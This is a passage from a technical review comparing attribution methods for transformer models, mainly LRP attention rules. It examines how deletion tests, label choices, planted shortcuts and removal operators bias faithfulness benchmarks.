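| Random | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Attention rollout | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| AtMan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Value-only | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
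| Full-softmax | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The two LRP rules score nearly the same on Flan-T5, but on Mixtral the full-softmax method has almost twice the top-1 accuracy of the other. Gradient-weighted rollout finds the answer about as often as the full-softmax method, but its IoU is much lower because it also assigns relevance to many other words. Integrated gradients is as uneven here as in the deletion tests, with a top-1 accuracy of 0.68 on one model and 0.10 on the other.

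AtMan, which turns down the attention to one token at a time and records the effect on the output, has the best IoU on Mixtral. But in the deletion test on IMDB reviews, it scores −0.20, worse than a random order. Achtibat and colleagues observe that AtMan does well on question answering but poorly on classification and next-word prediction. A SQuAD answer usually appears in one place in the passage, so a method can find it without being able to rank the hundreds of other tokens.

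As in the deletion tests on LLaMA 2, only part of the gap between the LRP rules comes from attention. Starting from the value-only method, Achtibat and colleagues changed the rules for one kind of layer at a time:

| Rules on Mixtral | Top-1 accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Value-only method throughout | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Full-softmax rule in attention | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Credit also split in gated layers | 0.78 | 0.57 |
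| Credit also sent through the router | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Attention accounts for 0.20 of the 0.46 gain in top-1 accuracy, and the router for 0.18. Changing the layers in a different order could shift these shares. Achtibat and colleagues describe Flan-T5 as having only standard attention and feed-forward layers. On that model, the same change in attention raises top-1 accuracy from 0.90 to 0.94. The value-only method's poor result on Mixtral is weak evidence against fixing attention weights, because much of the shortfall comes from layers that most transformers don't have.

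### Are the labels right?

Small mistakes in the labels can matter more than the choice of method. An earlier benchmark by Ferrando and colleagues marked the first subject in each sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. For example, in "When the guests arrive, the keys to the cabinet are missing", this would mark "guests" as the evidence for "are". Ferrando and colleagues reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT2-small, while Arras and colleagues got 0.81 with corrected labels. This 0.21 increase is three times the gap between the value-only and full-softmax rules on the same model.

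The corrected labels come from an automatic parser, which also makes mistakes. Arras and colleagues believe these errors don't noticeably affect the comparison between methods. That is reasonable if the errors are random, because random errors would lower every good method's score.

Even perfectly parsed labels may mark the wrong tokens, because a model doesn't necessarily use the words it should use according to grammar. In "These keys to the cabinet", for example, the word "These" also shows that the verb should be plural. If a model relied on "These", a faithful attribution would lose points for marking it. Known-answer tests with human or grammatical labels may thus measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods that score well on tests of the model itself often fail to find the words that people mark as evidence.

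The objection is stronger for SQuAD. In one example, Achtibat and colleagues asked Mixtral which country Normandy is in. The full-softmax method gave the most relevance to "France", the marked answer, while the value-only method gave the most to "Normandy". The test counts the second attribution as a failure. But Mixtral needs the word "Normandy" to identify the subject of the question, and it could probably answer from its training without the passage. Achtibat and colleagues present the SQuAD scores as a measure of plausibility, not faithfulness.

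The subject-verb test is less vulnerable to this problem. A model that picks the right verb form despite several misleading nouns must have used some other evidence, and the subject is the most obvious candidate. The reversal between model families can't come from the labels alone, because the sentences are nearly the same for all six models. It could still reflect real differences in the cues the models use.

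Marking the model's own answer instead of the human one can reduce the problem. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, did this with a version of LRP that assigns a rule to each basic mathematical operation, so it works on many architectures. They also used SQuAD v2 but included questions the models had answered wrongly.

| Model | Top-1 accuracy, human answer | Top-1 accuracy, model's answer |
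|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Flan-T5-large | 95.1% | 98.6% |

More than half of the apparent errors disappear when the attribution is scored against the model's answer instead of the correct one, so when a model picks the wrong words, the attribution tends to highlight those words. This is some evidence of faithfulness, but the test is easy to pass. Both models answer by choosing a start and an end position in the passage, so the output being explained belongs to one of the answer's tokens, and a residual connection leads directly back to that token. The results also don't compare the attention rules, because Lee and Millan Arias used the full-softmax rule only for Flan-T5.

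### Planting the evidence

A more direct reply to the objection is to train the model so that the researcher knows which tokens it uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, add artificial tokens to a dataset of real texts and let those tokens determine the label. They use three kinds of shortcut:

- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if a second special token is also in the text.
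- Two tokens determine the label by the order in which they appear.

They then check that the model learned the shortcut. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, BERT classifiers trained with the artificial examples were at least 99.7 percent accurate on new texts whose labels followed the shortcut. Classifiers trained only on the original data were right half the time, no better than chance. The artificial tokens were therefore the only useful evidence in those texts.

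The main score is the share of the shortcut's k tokens that rank in the top k. These are the results for BERT on the two film-review datasets. LIME, one of the baselines, fits a linear model to BERT's outputs on many randomly masked copies of the text.

| Method | SST-2, single | SST-2, two together | SST-2, ordered | IMDB, single | IMDB, two together | IMDB, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
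| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The size of the gradient scores well above the other methods, and Bastings and colleagues recommend it for finding simple shortcuts in BERT. It also did well on BERT in the subject-verb test but was close to random on Llama. In an LSTM, it found only about half of the tokens in most two-token shortcuts. The recommendation therefore doesn't seem to apply to other architectures.

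Integrated gradients with a zero baseline has exactly the same scores as gradient times input, whether it takes 100 steps or 1,000. BERT's first LayerNorm can explain this, because it acts directly on the embeddings and, like RMSNorm, cancels their scale along nearly the whole path. If the path scales everything that enters this LayerNorm, the gradient at $\alpha x$ is $1/\alpha$ times the gradient at $x$. Averaging over $m$ steps then gives

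$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{m}{k}\; x_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i} f(x) = \Big(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m\Big)\; x_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i} f(x).$$

This is gradient times input multiplied by a constant, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 doesn't change the ranking.

Bastings and colleagues didn't test rollout or any LRP rule. Their two-token shortcuts would suit a comparison of these rules, because both tokens are necessary, like "Ben" and "Lima". If one token mattered only by directing attention to the other, the value-only rule could miss it. But a trained model might copy both tokens to one position through the values and combine them in a feed-forward layer, in which case the value-only rule could find both.

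### Newer tests of attention

No published study seems to compare the value-only and full-softmax rules on planted shortcuts. In the closest experiment, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (*Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, 2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews in which certain actors' names went with positive or negative labels. These names appeared in 0.3 percent of the training reviews, but inserting a name that went with negative labels into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84 to 54 percent.

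They traced the effect to a few attention heads in the later layers. The most important head attended more to the planted name than to a random name, and its output pushed the prediction toward the associated label. Switching off the heads with the strongest effects cut the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6.

Head-based Token Attribution selects heads that strongly affect the prediction and multiplies each attention weight by the label information in the value it weights. Like the value-only rule, it takes the attention weights as given, but it counts only the direct effect of the selected heads. The test was to distinguish the planted name from a random name in the same review. Head-based Token Attribution and LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients, even though integrated gradients also follows the query-key path.

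This doesn't show that credit for queries and keys is unnecessary. Eshuijs and colleagues found that the keys and values of these heads both mattered, but they belonged to the same token, the name. A key that attracts more attention raises the weight on the name's value, so a method that credits only the value still ranks the name highly. To separate the effects of keys and values, a test needs one token that directs attention and another that carries the content.

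Researchers can build a transformer whose every computational step is known, instead of training one. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of such a model. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes these models as a way to check whether other interpretability tools give correct explanations.

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used four compiled programs, including one that reverses a list and one that sorts a list. For each attention head, the paper labels which of the queries, keys and values the program uses. Such labels are well suited to testing attention rules, but the paper uses them to test a method that finds components rather than one that scores input tokens.

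*Tracr* warns that compiled models are simpler than trained models and that results may not carry over. Compiled models also don't fully determine how to divide credit. If a program looks up the city for "Ben", we know that both "Ben" and "Lima" matter, but not how much credit each should get.

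## Do the metrics favour particular rules?

A deletion test can favor one attention rule over another just by how it removes a token, as the two-token example shows. The head in the example gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to values of 4 and 2, and outputs 3.5. The table lists how far the output drops when each of four operators removes one of the tokens. The placeholder is an invented neutral word with a key of 0 and a value of 3.

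| Removal operator | Drop for token 1 | Drop for token 2 | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the value, with attention frozen | 3.0 | 0.5 | Value-only |
| Zero the key and the value | 2.5 | 0.5 | Integrated gradients |
| Swap in the placeholder | 1.0 | −0.25 | Full-softmax |
| Hide the token from attention | 1.5 | −0.5 | Full-softmax |

The last column compares the drops with the credit that each gradient or LRP rule gives the two tokens. The value-only rule gives them 3.0 and 0.5, exactly the drops produced by zeroing the values with frozen attention. This match holds for any single head, because that operator removes only the term $A_i v_i$. If the test also zeroes the key, token 1's weight falls to 0.5 and token 2 offsets part of the loss. Integrated gradients comes closest to that result, with 2.51 and 0.82. The full-softmax rule gives 1.60 and 0.25, which is closest to the drops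 from the other two operators.

The bias absorbs almost half of the credit that the full-softmax rule assigns, and the small values that remain explain part of this closeness. Such differences in scale mostly don't affect published scores, but the operator can also change which ranking scores best.

### The same head, two winners

Suppose a head gives weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to values of 3, 5 and 1, so that its output is 3. Its scores before the softmax are $5 + \ln 3$, 5 and 5. The value-only rule gives the tokens 1.8, 1.0 and 0.2. The full-softmax rule gives them 0.9, 1.0 and −0.4, so it puts token 2 first. These are the areas between the LeRF and MoRF curves, counting the output as 0 once every token is gone:

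| Removal operator | Value-only ranking | Full-softmax ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the value, with attention frozen | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Hide the token from attention | 0.63 | 1.25 |

Each rule wins once, by a factor of two. Token 1 causes the disagreement. It has most of the attention, but its value equals the head's output, so hiding it changes nothing. In general, hiding token $i$ lowers the output by

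$$o - o_{\setminus i} = \frac{A_i\,(v_i - o)}{1 - A_i}.$$

The numerator is the derivative of the output with respect to the token's score. Hiding a token changes the attention weights but not the values, while zeroing values with frozen attention changes the values but not the weights.

Zeroing a whole embedding falls in between, and the result depends on the other scores. In this head, a zeroed token gets a score of 0, far below 5, so it loses nearly all its attention, which has nearly the same effect as hiding it. If all three original scores were 10 lower, the original weights and output would be the same, but a zeroed token would then have the highest score and take at least 97 percent of the attention. The first removal would therefore push the output below 0.1 under any ranking.

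Zeroing a token's embedding also leaves its position active in a real model. In LLaMA 2, which has no biases in these layers, a zero embedding produces a zero query in the first layer. The position then attends equally to itself and every earlier position, so from the next layer on it carries a mix of information from other tokens.

### Operators in the published tests

The main comparisons of attention rules use different operators, and their results differ too.

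| Removal operator | Used by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "UNK" token | Ali and colleagues | Value-only rule slightly above the plain gradient; full-softmax rule not tested |
| Zero embedding | Achtibat and colleagues | Full-softmax rule well ahead on LLaMA 2 |
| Zero embedding | Jantsch and colleagues | Splitting credit across both paths well ahead on Llama-3.1, if the gated layers also split it |
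| Attention mask | You and colleagues | Value-only rule closer to LOO on SST; each rule has the larger area on one dataset |

The operator may not explain the conflict between the LLaMA 2 and BERT results, because the model differed too. In the one-head arithmetic, hiding a token acts through the attention weights, which should favour a rule that follows them, yet the value-only rule agreed better with this operator on SST. That arithmetic may not hold in a full model, where the effect of a mask in one layer changes the values in the next.

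Huang and Chan provide a more direct test, though not of the LRP rules. They scored nine sets of attributions, one of them random, on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their test randomly deletes words, with higher-attribution words more likely to be deleted, and measures how much the model's predictions change. They ran it once with attention recomputed after each deletion and once with the original attention weights.

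Value Zeroing, one of the nine methods, gives only weak evidence that matching the operator to the method matters much in a trained model. It sets a token's value vector to zero and measures the effect, so frozen attention should suit it. On Llama, its average over five datasets rises from eighth place with recomputed attention to first with frozen attention, but nearly all of this rise comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing comes first with both kinds of attention. On Mistral, its rank on each dataset barely changes.

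### Zero as a shared reference point

Several attribution rules and faithfulness tests use zero to represent absence. Integrated gradients usually starts from zero embeddings. Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split of a product from Shapley values with a baseline of zero, and their rule for normalization from a Taylor expansion around zero. The value-only rule scores each value by the effect of setting it to zero with the weights fixed. Gradient times input estimates the effect of setting the input to zero by extending the local slope in a straight line. Many deletion tests also set embeddings or pixels to zero.

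In the two-token example, token 2 has a value of 2, so it helps the output when measured from a placeholder of zero but hurts it when measured from a neutral placeholder of 3. All four gradient and LRP rules give token 2 positive credit, so a test with the neutral placeholder would count all four as wrong about the sign of its effect.

It is less clear that zero-based tests inflate the scores of zero-based rules. Integrated gradients matches the LLaMA 2 test most closely, since it starts from the same zero embeddings that the test inserts. Yet it scored less than half as much as the full-softmax rule on both text tasks, so a shared reference point is not enough for a high score. The full-softmax rule also matches the test less closely than it seems to. Its derivation switches off an attention weight, whereas zeroing an embedding sets the token's attention score to zero, which still leaves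 it with some weight.

Any such advantage would also apply to both LRP rules, so it couldn't easily explain the gap between them. It could matter more in comparisons with plain rollout, which doesn't use the values and so has no zero reference for them.

There is better evidence that zero is a poor stand-in for "no information". Huang and Chan divide how far the prediction moves when some words are zeroed by how far it moves when the entire input is zeroed, so a typical score should be below 1. On BoolQ with Llama, all nine scores were between 1.5 and 2.4, so zeroing some of the words moved the prediction further from the original than zeroing all of them. When the model kept its original attention weights, the scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.71, which suggests that zeroed words disrupted where the model attended.

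### Tuning on the test

A method can also gain an advantage when its developers tune it with the same metric later used to rank it. Achtibat and colleagues chose their rules for the linear layers of image models using deletion scores. They made the comparison fairer by using the gamma rule with both the full-softmax method and the value-only rule. If only the full-softmax method had used it, that method's lead on ViT-B/16 would have been 3.66 points instead of 0.13, and readers might have credited the softmax path with a gain that came almost entirely from the linear layers.

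Their text experiments have no matching upgrade for the gated layers, where the two methods keep different rules.

Jantsch and colleagues chose equal weights for the value path and the query-key path after studying how deletion scores change with the weights. One of that study's datasets, a set of factual prompts, also appears in their main comparison. The overlap probably helped their results little, because equal weights were a compromise between tokens and internal components and not the best setting for either.

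Huang and Chan tuned their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, more aggressively. It multiplies each value by its attention weight and by a gradient, drops negative results and sums over several layers. For each dataset and model, they tried five options for the number of layers and kept the one that scored best on the same measure they report. If the options differed only by independent random noise, the best of five would beat the average by about 1.2 standard deviations.

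This matters because Grad-ELLM's leads are small. On Mistral, it averages 0.520 on the corrected deletion score, while the next two methods average 0.517 and 0.516. On Llama its lead is larger, 0.919 to 0.887, but it falls to fourth place when BoolQ is excluded.

Most of these benchmarks come from researchers who are proposing one of the competing methods. Even the general deletion test has this connection, since Wojciech Samek and Alexander Binder helped develop both it and LRP, and Samek is also an author of AttnLRP. These connections don't make a result wrong, but researchers know their own method best and have more reason to look for settings that suit it.

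Researchers who were not proposing an attention rule have tended to find smaller gaps. On BERT, the areas that You and colleagues report for the two LRP rules differ by only 5 or 6 percent, and Tan and colleagues called their own gap marginal. The gaps on LLaMA 2 were around 40 percent. The models and tests also differ, so authorship may not explain any of the difference in gap size.

### Scores that reward keeping more words

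The random deletions that Huang and Chan use come from an earlier test that has its own bias, towards methods with higher average attributions. That test rescales attributions to lie between 0 and 1 and treats them as probabilities. To measure sufficiency, it keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution and checks how much the model's prediction changes. On average, it keeps four times as many words for a method whose attributions average 0.4 as for one whose attributions average 0.1, so the prediction changes less for the first method even if it ranks the words no better.

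Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every attribution to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each input so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi .$$

$s_i$ is the attribution of word $i$, and $m$ is the number of words. Raising attributions of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 to a power of 2 gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01, which lowers the average from 0.47 to 0.33 and keeps the order. The reported score is the area under the curve from repeating the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95. The table shows sufficiency on IMDB with Llama before and after the correction. Higher is better in both columns, but values can't be compared between them.

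| Method | Words kept on average | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

The original score mostly follows the number of words kept. Random attributions rank second before the correction and last after it, while last-layer attention moves from second-last to first.

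The correction equalizes the average attribution but not the shape of the distribution, so a method can still score better by spreading its credit in a way that suits the test. Grad-ELLM replaces the softmax weights with rescaled query-key scores, which spreads credit over more words. On an ordinary deletion test with Llama, where only the order counts, restoring the softmax weights improved its score from 0.269 to 0.284. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their method suits tests of the whole distribution better than tests of the ranking. They show that spreading credit isn't enough to score well, since random attributions are the most evenly spread and do poorly.

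These experiments include neither LRP rule, but the bias could still affect a comparison between the two, because halving the credit through the values changes how evenly credit is spread over a text.

### When a metric can't separate the methods

Some metrics may not favour any rule because their scores barely depend on the attributions. *HiLRP* reports this on modern vision transformers for Faithfulness Correlation, which is based on removing random sets of features. Across 14 attribution methods and 10 image models, the average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085.

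Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, benchmark 13 methods on eight image models, using the same 1,000 photographs and processing throughout. They report the same range, to three decimals. The two papers share a lead author and many individual scores, so this benchmark doesn't independently confirm the result, but the paper describes the test in more detail.

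For each image, the benchmark removed 20 random sets of 224 pixels, each less than half a percent of the image's 50,176 pixels. Removing so few pixels probably has little effect on any prediction. If attributions and drops were unrelated, correlations based on 20 sets would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19} \approx 0.23$. The median standard deviation across images in the benchmark was 0.234, so individual scores look almost exactly like chance.

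An average over 1,000 images would have a standard error of about 0.007, so an average of 0.085 is unlikely to be noise alone. But no method does consistently better across the eight models. When Nishankar and colleagues tested for differences between the methods' ranks, they got a p-value of 0.57. They limit their conclusion to this configuration and leave larger pixel sets to future work.

The benchmark also takes the absolute value of every attribution before scoring it, which can give a correct explanation a low score. Suppose three features contribute 1, 2 and −3 to an output. An attribution with these values has a correlation of 1 with the effects of removing each feature. Its absolute values, 1, 2 and 3, have a correlation of −0.76. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the LRP rules all produce negative values, so this step could explain some of their near-zero scores.

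Faithfulness Correlation fails on vision transformers, but not every deletion test does. On ViT-B/16, the area between curves was 0.01 for a random order and 6.19 for the full-softmax rule. The area-between-curves test removes pixels cumulatively until none are left, so its changes are far larger than those in Faithfulness Correlation.

*HiLRP* proposes two replacement criteria: whether the attributions sum to the output (conservation), and whether they agree with Shapley values estimated for segments of the image. The conservation criterion favours the value-only rule almost by design, because Ali and colleagues introduced that rule to restore conservation. Meeting this criterion is also weak evidence that the credit goes to the right parts of the image. Integrated gradients conserves the output in theory, but its rank correlation with the Shapley values was only 0.19 to 0.28 on three models.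 *HiLRP*'s method had correlations of 0.42 to 0.53, although the relevance reaching the pixels summed to as little as 13% of the output on some models. The Shapley criterion is more informative, but computing Shapley values also requires removing parts of the image, so the choice of operator matters here too.

Localization scores are also biased. One test checks only whether a map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the object's bounding box. Nishankar and colleagues found that the boxes in their images cover 59 percent of the picture on average, so a random point usually passes. The test also favors smooth maps with a peak near the center. On Swin-B, a transformer that attends within local windows, Grad-CAM had a perfect score, but only 51 percent of its attribution fell on the object itself. On ViT-B/16, plain rollout scored 0.64, barely above the 0.61 for random points, while AttnLRP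 scored 0.83.

### Signed and absolute rankings

The choice between ranking tokens by signed or absolute relevance affects methods that can't assign negative values. In an additive model given a text of 100 words, one word might add 4 to the output, another subtract 2, and the other 98 do nothing. A correct signed attribution ranks the word that subtracts 2 last. Gradient-weighted rollout gives that word zero, so it lands at a random place among the irrelevant words.

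| Attribution | Area, signed ranking | Area, absolute ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a negative value | 5.88 | 2.00 |
| Negative value replaced by zero | 3.94 | 3.94 |

With a signed ranking, losing the negative value lowers the score by a third. With an absolute ranking, the correct attribution does worse, because the test removes the opposing word second and the output rises when it should fall. The second row is an average over the possible positions of the opposing word. The LLaMA 2 comparison uses signed rankings, which may partly explain why gradient-weighted rollout trails the full-softmax rule there. Both LRP rules can assign negative values, so the choice of ranking probably matters less when comparing them with each other.

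### Proposed repairs

Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge the common criticisms that deletion tests create inputs unlike the training data and depend on the replacement value. In response, they follow Blücher and colleagues in measuring the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. This score cancels the random baseline, which makes gentle and destructive operators easier to compare, but the operators can still produce opposite winners under it, as they did for the three-token head.

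Another approach is to replace words with plausible alternatives, so that the model still receives normal text. ReAGent, one of the attribution methods in Huang and Chan's comparison, uses a second language model to write the replacements. It took 17.5 seconds per review on Llama, compared with 0.3 seconds for Grad-ELLM. A replacement also adds new information. If "Quito" replaces "Lima" in the sentence about the letter to Ben, the score for "Lima" falls partly because the sentence now supports a different answer, so the test measures the effect of swapping the cities rather than the effect of removing "Lima".

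Tests of internal components can replace activations with realistic ones from another prompt. Jantsch and colleagues did this because they were concerned that zeroing components might produce unnatural activations. On 200 prompts like "John gave a book to", they compared their scores for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B with the effects of activation patching. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, which they attribute to about 900 heads that have almost no effect and whose order is mostly noise. So the most important heads stayed largely the same when the operator changed. They tested only the default setting, in which credit follows both paths, so the result doesn't show whether the value-only setting would agree less with patching.

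Retraining deals with unfamiliar inputs more thoroughly. In the ROAR benchmark, Hooker and colleagues remove the highest-ranked pixels from the training and test images, train a new model on what remains, and measure how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on images with gaps, the fall in accuracy can't be due to the gaps being unfamiliar. But the new model may learn to use features that the original model ignored. In the film review with both "superb" and "excellent", it could rely on whichever word remains. This is a serious drawback for testing attention rules, because the retrained model may also have different attention patterns.

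Fine-tuning a model on randomly masked inputs needs only one extra round of training, and every rule can then be computed and tested on the same adapted model. However, the results apply to that model and not necessarily to the original. BERT needs less adaptation than most models because its pretraining already replaces some words with a mask token. You et al. instead hid words through the attention mask, which BERT normally uses only for padding, and they note that this may shift inputs away from the training data.

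The easiest fix is to report results for several operators side by side. Huang and Chan's two versions are particularly useful for attention because they measure different effects. With frozen attention weights, the test measures the content that words supplied in the original run. With recomputed weights, it also measures how removing those words redirects attention.

However, the difference between the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the query-key path, because the effect of changing a key depends on the token's value. In the two-token example, zeroing the key of token 1 lowers the output by 0.5 if its value is still there, but raises the output by 0.5 if its value is already zero, because more attention goes to token 2. A frozen-weight test also can't be used to choose between the value-only and full-softmax rules, since it removes the effect of the query-key path, which is where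 the two rules differ.
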